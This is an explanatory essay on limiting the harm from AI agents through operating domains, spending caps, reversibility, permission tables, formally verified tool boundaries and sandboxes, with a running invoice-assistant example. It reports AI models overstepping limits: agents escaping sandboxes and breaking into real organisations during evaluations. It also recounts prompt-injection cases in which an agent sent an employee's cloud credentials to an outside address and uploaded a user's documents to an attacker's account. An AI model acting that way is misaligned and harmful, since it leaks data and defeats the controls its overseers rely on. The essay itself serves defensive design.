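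Cars also collide in many ways other than from ahead or behind. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also cite American Automobile Association tests in which automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at junctions. This variety matters because a guard that does not detect a car coming from the side will not respond at all. Some engineers argue that it matters less in the last second, when a car can do little except brake or swerve, which is reasonable about the choice of response but not about detection. With present technology, a backup guard can therefore support a narrow claim, for example that the car will brake for large objects directly ahead, but only a much weaker claim about road safety in general.

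Bloomfield and Rushby suggest two ways to reduce the demands on a single crude guard. Engineers can provide several backup guards, each suited to particular driving conditions, or they can change the vehicle's task. For example, a driverless shuttle bus that runs on its own track does not need sophisticated learned perception to cope with other traffic.

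## Limits on where, when and how much a system operates

Simple guards struggle in city traffic because so many different things can happen there. Engineers can sometimes avoid this problem by keeping the machine out of the city. A system's operational design domain is the set of environments in which engineers have designed and approved it to operate. The standard automotive definition, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes, covers the environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular roads and traffic. A driverless lorry's domain might be dry motorways in daylight. An operating envelope also includes limits on quantity and duration, such as how much money a program may spend or how long it may run.

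In the formal safety claim, a domain shrinks the environment E. The bound must still hold for every policy in Π, but in fewer situations, so it is easier to prove. However, the argument now also depends on the system staying inside its domain or stopping safely when it leaves.

### Noticing the edge

Engineers can enforce an operating domain only if they can measure its limits. For a railway system that works from photographs of a part, *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes limits on brightness, rotation (30 degrees either way) and how far the part may shift in the picture (5 millimetres). Ordinary software can check the brightness limit, and a bracket that holds the part in place can enforce the other two.

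Open environments are harder to describe. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) starts from expert-written scenarios that list the weather, moving objects such as drones and birds, and scenery such as the sun's position. The engineers first write a domain for the whole system, then refine it into one for the learned component. The two domains do not always match, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out. For instance, light rain may be within the system's domain, but a raindrop on the lens produces an image unlike anything in the training data.

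That paper also notes that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. Engineers could train a second model to flag unfamiliar inputs, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) excludes neural networks from this job because such a detector would need its own training, assurance and "another ODD". Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, reports major improvements in detecting unusual images but says that no method is guaranteed to detect everything new. A safety argument that relies on a learned detector therefore again depends on an assumption about model behaviour. Where possible, it is better to set limits that a clock, a thermometer or a satellite receiver can detect, even if this excludes some conditions in which the system would have worked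 well.

The system also needs a safe way to stop operating when conditions move outside its domain. A self-driving car might slow down and stop, or ask a person to drive. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) argue that the risk of asking a person lies in the handover, because people who supervise a competent system tend to become slow and disengaged. Stopping takes time, and if fog forms suddenly, the car may already be outside its domain when it starts to brake. It therefore has to be able to stop safely in conditions that the designers excluded from normal driving.

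A system can also fail badly without leaving its domain. The statistical guarantees of learning theory apply only to inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Dietterich warns that if real use concentrates on a region that the data covered poorly, the error can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the invoice assistant reads 100,000 trial invoices and gets only the 100 in euros wrong, which makes it 99.9 per cent accurate. If the company then opens a Paris office and a fifth of its invoices arrive in euros, the assistant will get that fifth wrong, even though euros were already in its domain. Dietterich's remedy is to collect data deliberately for every scenario and check the model's behaviour between the examples. This should help with the scenarios that somebody lists, but a fraudster can look for one missing from the list.

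### Changing the task

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend thinking about assurance when first deciding what the system is for, because a change at that stage may make a simple guard sufficient. For instance, if the driverless shuttle has its own track, safety depends on keeping people and vehicles off the track rather than on the open question of how well the shuttle recognises other road users. Engineers can help keep the track clear with fences and gates that anyone can inspect. However, tracks are expensive, and the shuttle can go only where they are laid.

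The boundary of the unmanned aircraft's permitted area is called a geofence, and the guard must turn the aircraft back before it crosses. At 30 m/s and a 30-degree bank, the aircraft turns with a radius of about 159 metres. If it is flying straight at the boundary, the guard must start the turn at least that far away, plus 30 metres for every second of delay and a margin for wind and position errors. A geofence does not protect anyone inside it, so the argument is complete only if safety requires nothing more than staying inside the area.

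The company could also change the assistant's task so that it only selects which purchase order to pay, and the payment system takes the bank account from the original order. The assistant could still select the wrong order, but a forged invoice with "updated" bank details could no longer redirect a payment, because the assistant couldn't enter an account number.

### Many small domains

If a system has one large domain, it must always be ready for the worst conditions that the domain includes. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, show how costly this can be for a car following another. They use Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for driving at a safe distance. If both cars are travelling at speed v, the rear car must keep a gap of at least:

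d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v²/(2B)

Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest possible acceleration during that time, b is the weakest braking it can be relied on to achieve, and B is the strongest braking the front car might achieve. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance in which the front car might stop.

In their example, both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 0.3 g (g is the acceleration due to gravity), and the front car can brake at 1 g. If the rear car might be on ice and its minimum braking is therefore only 0.05 g, it has to stay 695 metres behind. If its minimum braking is 0.6 g, 40.5 metres is enough. A car with a single domain that included icy roads would have to leave the longer gap even on a warm summer day.

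Koopman and colleagues therefore divide the domain into many small ones, called micro-domains or micro-ODDs, and calculate the worst case separately for each. The car switches between them as conditions change. If none of them applies, it enters a defensive mode, which usually means stopping. Developers can also start with a car that drives below 20 km/h almost everywhere and add faster micro-domains as they validate them.

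Bloomfield and Rushby apply this idea to guards in their architecture 8. Their architecture 7 puts one conventional backup guard behind several different learned perception systems. Architecture 8 extends this with several such guards and a detector that selects the right one for the current micro-domain. In slow traffic, for example, it might select a guard that uses forward radar and emergency braking. On a motorway, it might select one that uses cameras to look further ahead, interprets the images without machine learning, and reduces speed. Handling one micro-domain is easier than handling every kind of road, so each guard should raise fewer false alarms and intervene less abruptly than a single general guard would.

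The detector becomes part of the trusted base, because the proof for dry roads does not apply if the detector selects the dry-road micro-domain on ice. The car may then be following at 40 metres when it needs to be 695 metres behind. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that it is still uncertain whether the car has selected the right micro-domain. They consider the use of micro-domains an improvement because it separates what engineers can prove from what they have to estimate.

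Whether it is an improvement depends on how hard the detector's job is. Bloomfield and Rushby think the job is rather simple and may not need AI. This is plausible for telling a motorway from a traffic jam. Ice is harder to detect, because the danger depends on the patch of road under each tyre, while a weather service reports averages. Instead of detecting ice, the system could switch to a cautious micro-domain whenever the temperature is near freezing and there has been recent rain or snow, as Koopman and colleagues suggest. A thermometer and a weather record can provide the data for that rule, though the car will sometimes drive slowly when it doesn't need to.

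### Limits for language-model agents

A language model's domain is less obvious. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) proposes extending operational design domains to general AI systems, because a model with no defined use has too many possible applications for anyone to assess its risks. Dietterich similarly says that general-purpose AI has no defined domain except in narrow applications.

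Hsu and colleagues propose such domains for agents in finance. In their working draft, a domain specifies the use case, data, customers, jurisdiction and cost of failure, and they list 52 candidate use cases. An agent should recognise when a request falls outside its domain, then halt, refuse or escalate. For example, a market research agent should refuse to take part in margin calls, which are demands that an investor deposit more money. But if only the agent can recognise the boundary, safety again depends on an assumption about its behaviour. The company can avoid relying on that assumption by giving the agent no access to the margin-call system.

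Limits on quantity are easier to enforce because software can count actions without interpreting them. *Agent Contracts* (2026) describes a software wrapper that checks an agent's number of steps, external calls and elapsed time before each action, and halts the agent when it reaches a limit, regardless of the model's behaviour. The framework also tells the model how much of its budget remains, but only as a best-effort measure, since the model may not act on the information.

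Spending on the model is slightly harder to limit. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the surrounding software receives a call's token count only when the call ends. Suppose the software starts a new call whenever total spending is below a budget B, and each call can cost at most m. Spending can then reach almost B + m, or almost B + km if k calls run at once. To stay within B, the software must reserve m from the remaining budget before starting each call. This works only if m is a real maximum, which a provider can guarantee by capping the length of each call.

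*Token Budgets* (2026) catalogues 63 incidents in which agents overran their budgets. The catalogue cannot show how common overruns are, because it includes only overruns. The paper's comparison of remedies is more useful. A program can bypass a cap applied by the customer's code, but not one applied on the provider's servers. However, a provider's cap on a session cannot limit each agent in it separately, or total spending across several providers.

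The number of copies matters for the same reason. If each copy of an agent has its own allowance, an agent that can copy itself can multiply its allowance. Hsu and colleagues rank creating or delegating to other agents as the most consequential of their twelve classes of action, above moving funds, and describe it as "amplifying". They also warn that several agents together can complete an action that none could perform alone. A limit on total harm therefore has to apply to the shared resource, such as the bank account, however many agents draw on it.

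Singapore's authorities have begun to recommend such arrangements. A national framework from January 2026 advises organisations to limit risks in advance by choosing suitable uses and restricting agents' autonomy and access, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). In July the country's financial regulator proposed assessing agents' actions before they take effect, but Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that the proposal is not regulatory guidance.

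### Bounding the invoice assistant's losses

Suppose the payment system rejects any transfer from the assistant above £2,000, and any transfer after the tenth in one day. Every five days a clerk reconciles the accounts, comparing each payment with the company's own records of orders and deliveries. If she finds a payment that should not have gone out, she suspends the assistant. The most the company can lose through its payments before she does so is:

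£2,000 × 10 × 5 = £100,000

This bound holds for every policy that can send requests to the payment system. In the formal claim, the harm is a direct loss above £100,000, and ε is the probability that the caps or the reconciliation fail.

The caps must be enforced outside the model, in software that the assistant cannot change, and they must cover every copy of it and every route to the bank account. If the daily count resets at midnight but the clerk reconciles at noon, the five days from noon on Monday to noon on Saturday include parts of six calendar days. The assistant could then, by accident or design, make 60 payments in that time and lose £120,000. The company can fix this by reconciling at midnight or by counting payments over a rolling 24-hour period.

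Reconciliation is the weaker premise. The clerk needs records that the assistant cannot edit, because an assistant that could mark goods as delivered could make a false invoice look genuine. Each reconciliation that misses the problem allows another £100,000 of losses. If each one had an independent 90 per cent chance of finding it, the chance of losing more than £200,000 would be 1 per cent. But that 90 per cent would depend on a premise about what the assistant's bad payments look like, as does the record of a clerk who reviews transfers. The company must also act on what the clerk finds. If it corrects each bad payment as an isolated mistake and leaves the assistant running, the allowance renews every five days, and the company could lose £7.3 million over the 73 such periods in a year.

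The bound covers only direct payment losses, not the harm if the assistant reveals suppliers' bank details or fails to pay a supplier that then stops delivering. The caps can make late payment more likely. If the company makes 50,000 payments a year, about 137 a day, the assistant can make only 3,650 of them, and people have to make the rest. Raising the daily cap to 137 would raise the bound to £1.37 million. Daily reconciliation would then reduce it to £274,000 but give the clerk much more work.

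### Delaying and undoing effects

Making the assistant's actions reversible also limits losses. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three requirements for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the agent or its owner must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. A completed bank transfer fails the second and third requirements. An email to a supplier fails the third, even if the company deletes its own copy.

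Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools that agents can use. They put 333 in the lowest class, which includes tools that only read data. Of the other 203, they put 115 in the highest class, for effects that nobody can undo. The ratings are drafts made with AI assistance. One of them reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and left 75 unchanged and made 67 more severe. The draft ratings may therefore overstate how much people can undo.

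A company can require a person's approval for every action that is hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi tested this kind of rule on recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. They could trace 29 successful attacks each to a particular action. A rule requiring approval before any action that changed something would have covered 18 of them. Their own rule, which also treated some web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data, would have covered all 29. It would have triggered 1,904 approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs, only nine more than the simpler rule. The recordings cannot show whether people would have refused the harmful actions, or how carefully they would have read each request after seeing many others.

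Undoing an action can itself cause harm. In tests where a colleague had edited a file after the agent did, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work. Merging the two sets of changes worked when they were in different paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve changes that overlapped.

Some systems prepare compensating actions, such as a refund for a charge, for actions they cannot simply reverse. The idea comes from database design, where engineers divide a long transaction into steps and give each step a compensation. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM prepares compensations in advance and runs them in reverse order after a failure, while STRATUS has an "undo agent" that keeps a stack of completed actions. A language model writes SagaLLM's recovery logic, so a safety argument that relies on that recovery needs either an assumption about the model or an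 independent check of what it writes.

For the invoice assistant, delay is simpler than compensation. The payment system can hold each transfer until the clerk has reconciled it. Until then, the company can cancel the transfer without asking anyone, and no money has reached an outsider, so all three of Waghmare and Sufi's requirements can be met. If the clerk catches every bad payment, the company loses nothing to them. The hold delays payment by up to five days, which matters little for an invoice due in a month but may forfeit a discount for early payment. The caps are still worth keeping, because they limit how much can go out if the clerk misses a bad payment.

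### Pressure to widen the limits

Limits that work tend to look unnecessary. Dietterich, drawing on the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, says that systems tend to migrate towards the edges of safety as organisations cut budgets and staff. The invoice assistant's limits multiply, so a few modest changes can have a large effect. If the company raises the payment cap to £5,000, allows 40 payments a day and reconciles every ten days, the bound rises from £100,000 to £2 million. A different manager might make each change for a good reason, without anyone calculating the total.

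Users seem to loosen limits as they gain experience. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. These experienced users may have been right, since they had seen the agent work and had perhaps learned which tasks suited it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic believes models could handle more autonomy than they get in practice. But hundreds of successful sessions are evidence of how the model usually behaves, and a hard limit is meant to protect the company when the model does something else.

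Hsu and colleagues would attach an expiry date and a list of invalidating changes to every reliability claim, so that changes to the limits are visible. Adding a new domain, allowing a more consequential class of action or removing a critical control would ordinarily void the claim until someone reassessed it. Dietterich recommends counting near misses, including those in which luck or someone else's quick reaction prevented the harm. A car's own log may show that it kept the required distance even though a pedestrian had to jump clear. The company could record how often the assistant reaches a cap and how often the clerk cancels a held payment. It could then require the finance director to review those figures, and the new worst-case loss, before anyone raises a limit.

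## Permissions and verified boundaries for agents

The caps on the invoice assistant's payments protect the company only if the assistant has no other way to move money. Someone has to decide what it can access and make sure it can access nothing else. Security engineers have worked on this problem since the 1960s, when people who did not trust one another began to share computers.

### Least privilege and the reference monitor

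By the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted staff with different security clearances to use the same machines. Its existing defences kept outsiders away from the computer but did not stop a malicious user with a legitimate account, who could write and run any program he liked. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do.

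Anderson draws the list as a table, with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing it might use. Part of the invoice company's table might look like this:

| | Incoming mail | Purchase orders | Approved accounts | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | read | read | none | request |
| Clerk | read | read | read | cancel |
| Finance director | read | read, create | read, change | read |

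Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed principles for filling in such a table. The best known is least privilege: every program and user should have only the privileges their job requires. This limits the damage from any one error and leaves fewer programs to inspect when something goes wrong. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing whatever the table does not expressly permit. People notice a forgotten permission because the assistant's work stops, but a forgotten prohibition goes unnoticed until the assistant does the forbidden thing.

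Companies often give agents more permissions than they need. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the examples of a calendar tool with administrator rights over a whole workspace and a program that can write to a database it only needs to read.

The assistant's row of the table is not enough to determine what it can do. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that one must also ask whether a user can change the table, or change who may change it, and so on. The table gives the assistant no access to the list of approved accounts, but the assistant reads the accounts mailbox. If the finance director's password-reset links go there, the assistant could take over her login and edit the list.

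Anderson gives three requirements for the monitor. It must be tamper-proof, because a program that can alter the monitor can switch off the protection. It must check every access, because any program exempt from checking becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standards. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works.

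The HIS 635, a commercial system of the time, failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check while most of the operating system ran, and programs needed the operating system for input and output. Treating the operating system as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to analyse.

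### Telling an agent and stopping it

A standing instruction to the assistant such as "never email anyone outside the company" fails all three of Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor. Attackers can override it through other text the model reads. Nothing forces the model to apply it before each action, and nobody can analyse the billions of weights that determine its effect. The company doesn't need the instruction if the assistant has no tool for sending email and no network connection to a mail server.

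Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, makes the same distinction. Training, instructions and learned filters affect what an agent tends to do, while isolation and access controls limit what it can do. The first kind of defence has become quite good but still fails sometimes. On one test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1 per cent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 per cent of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. An automatic reviewer in the programming agent Claude Code stops about 83 per cent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

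These defences look for signs that someone other than the user is directing the agent, and sometimes there are none. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that resembled a routine task. The prompt included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic comments that a human contractor would have done the same. The attack would have failed with any model if the agent had been unable to access the credentials, or if its network connection had allowed only approved destinations.

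Asking the user to approve each action is a weaker guarantee, because it relies on the user's attention. Claude Code users approved about 93 per cent of such requests. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness, but Anthropic concluded that people paid less attention to each request as the number of requests grew.

In the formal safety claim, a missing permission restricts every policy in Π. A permission table cannot guarantee this by itself because the software that enforces it may contain a mistake. Engineers would like to prove that the software enforces the table correctly.

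### A model that may return anything

Moon and Varshney give such a proof for the software that connects a language model to its tools. They begin by making the model's possible requests into a type, which in programming means a fixed set of values that a variable can hold. For the invoice assistant, the type might contain four kinds of action:

- ReadMessage(message number)
- LookUpOrder(order number)
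- RequestTransfer(account, amount)
- AskClerk(order number)

A small program, the parser, turns the model's text into one of these values. The safety argument depends on the parser producing a valid action, but not on that action matching the model's text. If the parser misreads a request for £200 as one for £2,000, the result is still a RequestTransfer, and the software that processes it has to deal with the wrong amount.

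Moon and Varshney write their software in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They represent the model as a procedure with no body. The checker can use only the type of the value that this procedure returns, so a proof must hold for every action of that type. Programmers call this technique "havoc". It allows the model to be treated as an untrusted component, because the proof holds whether the actions come from a hostile model, a broken one or a random number generator.

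The surrounding software is a transition system, which has five parts:

- a set of states, recording what the software remembers, such as the approved accounts and the transfers already made
- the set of actions
- a set of boundary events, meaning effects that leave the software, such as "£450 sent to account X", together with a no-effect event
- an initial state
- a transition relation, which gives the events and next states that can follow when the software receives a particular action in a particular state

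Every action must have at least one possible outcome in every state, so the software needs a defined response even to an absurd request. That response is usually to do nothing.

The boundary policy is the rule that these events must obey. (It has nothing to do with the policy the model follows.) Write it as B(s, a, e, s′), which is true if the software may respond to action a in state s by producing event e and moving to state s′. For the assistant, B might be:

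if e sends amount m to account x, then x is on the approved list in s, m is at most £2,000, and fewer than ten transfers have gone out in the last 24 hours

B restricts only the effects of requests, so the assistant can request a forbidden transfer any number of times without violating the policy, provided that the software produces the no-effect event each time.

### The theorem and its proof

Real software has many details that make it hard to reason about, so Moon and Varshney use two transition systems: a simple abstract model and a detailed description of the implementation. Each has its own version of the boundary policy. The proof also specifies which abstract states and events correspond to which implementation states and events. The theorem has two assumptions.

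The first is abstract safety. Whatever sequence of actions the abstract model receives, every step it takes must satisfy the abstract boundary policy.

The second is refinement, which means that the implementation never does anything the abstract model could not do. It has three conditions:

- The two initial states correspond.
- Suppose the two systems are in corresponding states and the implementation takes a step in response to some action. Then the abstract model can take a step in response to the same action, with a corresponding event, and the two systems end in corresponding states.
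- If the abstract step satisfies the abstract policy, the matching implementation step satisfies the implementation's policy.

The conclusion is that every step of the implementation satisfies its boundary policy, however the model chooses its actions. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take any run of the implementation, and list the actions it received. Assume nothing about why the model chose them.
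2. The two systems start in corresponding states, by the first refinement condition.
3. If they are in corresponding states after some number of steps, the abstract model can match the implementation's next step, by the second condition. They are then in corresponding states again.
4. Repeating this produces a complete run of the abstract model with exactly the same actions.
5. Abstract safety covers every sequence of actions, so it covers this one. Every step of the abstract run therefore satisfies the abstract policy.
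6. By the third condition, every step of the implementation's run satisfies the implementation's policy.

This proof is by induction, like the one for the recoverable set. It also covers a model that chooses at random, because once the random choices are made, the result is an ordinary sequence of actions.

Dafny checks both assumptions. For abstract safety, engineers prove that a property holds in the initial state and that every possible action preserves it. In the invoice example, they would show that the software sends a transfer only after comparing the account with the list, the amount with the cap, and the recent transfers with the daily limit. Because the proof covers an arbitrary action, they don't need to test each possible invoice separately.

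The theorem itself is about events in a mathematical description. To apply it to the company's money, Moon and Varshney add a corollary that requires effect exclusivity, which here means that every outside effect available to the model appears as one of these events. Dafny cannot check this requirement, because a network connection that someone forgot to include would not be in the description.

A deployed system can then fail in three ways: the refinement proof may be wrong, some effect may bypass the boundary, or the boundary policy may not express what its writers wanted. Dafny rejects an incorrect proof but does not detect the other two failures.

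### The PocketFlow case

Moon and Varshney tested the method on PocketFlow, a very small open-source framework for building agents. A PocketFlow program is a graph of steps. A central loop runs one step, reads the label it returns, and follows the matching arrow to the next step. Larger frameworks have a similar loop, so PocketFlow is a reasonable first test, although it is far simpler than most commercial software.

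The interface had four types of action. The boundary policy let the agent read files only in its workspace folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps. Dafny translated the verified program into Python, the language PocketFlow runs in. When the researchers gave the translated program a mix of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

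People have usually had to write proofs like this by hand, which is slow and expensive. Moon and Varshney had two Claude models write the specifications, the descriptions of the software and the proofs, then revise the proofs when Dafny rejected them. Letting models write the proofs is safe because Dafny checks each one regardless of who wrote it. Dafny can also confirm that software meets a specification, but it can't check whether the specification is a good one.

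The researchers added two protections against bad specifications. One was an information barrier. The model that wrote the safety property saw a description of the interface and a template, but not the code, because a model that had seen the code might simply describe it, and any program satisfies an accurate description of itself. The other was a set of three automatic gates:

- The specification had to be valid Dafny.
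- Verification had to fail when the researchers removed the main content of the proof.
- Verification had to fail when they put a plausible mistake into the proof.

They ran the process four times, on a file-reading workflow and a document-retrieval workflow, with and without the barrier. Every path through the two workflows passed the gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Verification took between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds per path. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, so most of the effort went into writing the material for Dafny to check.

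One of the accepted specifications provided no protection. The retrieval workflow was supposed to read only documents on an approved list, but the template had no field for documents, though it had similar fields for tool calls and approved tools. With the barrier in place, the models used the tool-call field for documents, so the rule "every recorded tool call is on the approved list" restricted which documents the agent could read. Without the barrier, the models could see that the code recorded documents somewhere else, and they left the tool-call field empty throughout. The rule was then true whatever the agent read, because there were no recorded tool calls.

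Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. The gates missed it because they tested a different part of the proof. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that each protected record can contain something. That would catch this mistake, but a person would still have to read the specification and judge whether it describes the intended restriction.

The published theorem for the file rule requires each recorded file path to begin with the path of the workspace folder. This constrains only the text of the path, and a link inside the folder may point to a file outside it. Anthropic mentions this problem in its own products and resolves links before it checks paths. Unless PocketFlow's software does the same, the agent could read a file outside its workspace even if the proof is correct.

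### Why a command line weakens the guarantee

Moon and Varshney's guarantee weakens as the set of possible actions grows. Suppose the assistant can only select a purchase order, as in the redesign that stops it from entering account numbers, and the payment system also takes the amount from the order. With 400 open orders, the assistant can cause at most 400 different transfers, and a clerk could inspect them all before the company switched the assistant on.

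Suppose the company adds a fifth action, RunCommand(text), which passes the text to the computer's command line. This adds only one entry to the type, but the text can be any program. To decide whether a command is safe, the boundary policy would have to predict what the program will do, and Franco and Gershenson prove that no method can do that in every case. If the policy allows only a few exact commands, the interface is narrow again. If it allows all of them, Dafny can still prove that the software obeys the policy, but the policy no longer forbids anything important. The approved list of tools in the PocketFlow case has the same weakness, because the theorem covers which tools the agent calls, not what they do. If one of them is a command line, the theorem does little to limit what the agent can do.

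Anderson had noticed something similar in 1972. He thought that engineers could build a secure system on existing computers if users could only send queries to a database, but not if they could write their own programs.

The number of actions available to an agent is a poor measure of how narrow its permissions are. If an assistant's only action is SendEmail(recipient, text), a boundary policy can easily restrict the recipient, but the policy cannot check whether the text is true. Harms that depend on the meaning of a permitted message need other methods. Combinations of actions are another difficulty. In Errico's example, an agent with permission to read customer records and permission to send email can leak the records by reading them and then emailing them. A boundary policy could forbid that sequence, since the state can record what the agent has read, but this requires rules on where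 data may flow.

Errico proposes judging each action by whether it fits the user's original request and what the agent has done since. This could catch leaks that fixed rules miss. But someone or something has to interpret the request, and if another language model does it, the safety argument again depends on how a model behaves. Errico also keeps a separate class of forbidden actions, which a fixed rule blocks in every context. A claim that covers every policy in Π can rely only on rules of that kind.

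Narrow interfaces also make agents less useful. An invoice assistant can do most of its job with four actions, but a programming agent cannot, because its job is to write and run arbitrary programs.

### Sandboxes

Developers leave the interface for such agents broad and run their programs in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, network addresses and devices a program can use. The operating system or a hypervisor enforces the limits, so they apply to any command the agent issues.

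Moon and Varshney call sandboxes audited rather than proved. Experts review and attack the code, and developers repair the flaws they find. Anderson wrote that if a team of testers fails to break into a system, we can conclude only that its security is unknown. That seems too harsh for software that capable attackers have tried to break for many years, but testing does not give proof. Proof is possible at this level too. In 2009, researchers verified a small operating-system kernel, seL4, though their proof excluded hardware faults. The usual sandboxes run on much larger systems such as Linux, and a proof about an agent's typed actions does not cover faults in the operating system underneath.

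Moon and Varshney recommend using both. The verified boundary stops forbidden requests, and the sandbox limits the damage if something goes around it.

Code that Claude runs in Anthropic's chat service runs in a container on the company's servers and cannot reach the user's computer. Its files last for only one session. Claude Code, by contrast, works on the user's own machine, because programmers want it to edit their files. At first it relied on permission requests alone. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) announced a sandbox that restricts both file and network access. Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking each time, which reduced permission requests by 84 per cent.

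That sandbox has several exemptions by Anderson's standard. According to Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026, it is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and some helper programs, including local connectors to other services, run with the user's full access. If the sandbox cannot start, commands run without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, with or without someone's approval depending on the user's settings. These choices make the product easier to use, and users can turn off both the fallback and the retry. But a company that relies on the sandbox in a safety argument has to check the settings on every machine. It can also run the whole program inside a container or virtual machine, which Anthropic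 recommends for putting one boundary around all the agent's tools.

Claude Cowork, a product for office work, has used a virtual machine from the start, because its users cannot be expected to judge shell commands. Only the folders the user selects are visible inside it. At first the entire agent ran there, and no outside component could grant it an exception. But the product stopped working whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside. Now only the code the agent runs stays in the virtual machine. Anthropic says this made little difference to security, since the virtual machine still controls what the code can reach. Anthropic also moved local connectors outside, which makes them part of the trusted base, so each company's administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

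Isolation also prevents the company's own security software from monitoring the agent inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators export a log afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

Willison (2026), a software developer, praised Anthropic's account and complained that makers of sandboxes rarely document them well enough for users to judge how far to trust them. Anthropic's account is useful partly because it describes failures, including one in which settings in a project folder could make Claude Code run a command before it had asked the user whether to trust the folder. Anthropic fixed this by ignoring the settings until the user had agreed. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned in the 1970s that checks must also cover start-up, recovery and maintenance.

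Another failure involved Cowork's list of approved network addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service for the product to work. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The upload passed through the network filter, which allowed it because the rule checked the destination but not whose account the data went to. Anthropic changed the filter to accept only requests with the session's own credentials, and concluded that approving an address means approving everything that someone can do there. It also noted that the established isolation software had held up, and that it had written the failed filter itself.

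### Effect exclusivity in 2026

In all of these cases, developers found the problem through research or an outside report. In the summer of 2026, agents reached outside systems that nobody meant them to reach. Anthropic had already said that Claude models sometimes left a sandbox to complete a task. In July, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations' systems during evaluations whose isolation was misconfigured. The same month, agents in an OpenAI evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

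Moon and Varshney's theorem assumes effect exclusivity without establishing it, so these incidents do not contradict the theorem, but they are evidence about how often the assumption is false. Both companies employ specialists in isolating agents, and both had good reason to be careful because they were testing models' ability to attack computers. An ordinary business should not assume that it will do better. The failure rate is probably lower for an invoice assistant with four actions, since these evaluations gave agents wide powers in environments built for testing, but nobody has published a figure for either case.

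The incidents also complicate Moon and Varshney's claim that effect exclusivity, the condition behind their guarantee, does not weaken as models become more capable. They are right in the sense that a model's ability does not change whether the system has an unlisted route out. But a weaker model may never find a route that a stronger one finds within an hour. A company may therefore run an agent for two years without an incident, conclude that its isolation is sound, and discover the gap only after it upgrades the model. The guarantee carries over to a new model only if effect exclusivity already held, and an uneventful record with the old model is weak evidence that it did.

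This limits how low the company can set ε in its safety claim. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody accidentally gives the assistant an unlisted way to make payments, for example by connecting its computer to the wrong network. The set Π includes a policy that constantly looks for such a route and uses it as soon as it finds one. A claim that covers every policy in Π therefore cannot have an ε much below 1 per cent, however good the proof about the payment software is. To lower ε, the company has to make such accidents less likely or add a second barrier that still blocks payments when one happens.

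Some of this work is routine. The company can run the assistant on a machine that can connect only to the mail reader, the order database and the payment system, with equipment outside the machine enforcing the restriction. A bank password in the mailbox is then much less dangerous, because the assistant cannot reach the bank's website. The mail reader can also withhold password-reset messages from the assistant. Before each new version goes live, an engineer can run a test program in the assistant's place and check that it cannot connect to forbidden addresses. The assistant should not start if the isolation fails to start, which is the opposite of Claude Code's default. A separate system can record all outgoing traffic and compare it with the actions that the payment software recorded. Any effect without a matching action shows that the payment software is not recording everything the assistant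 does.

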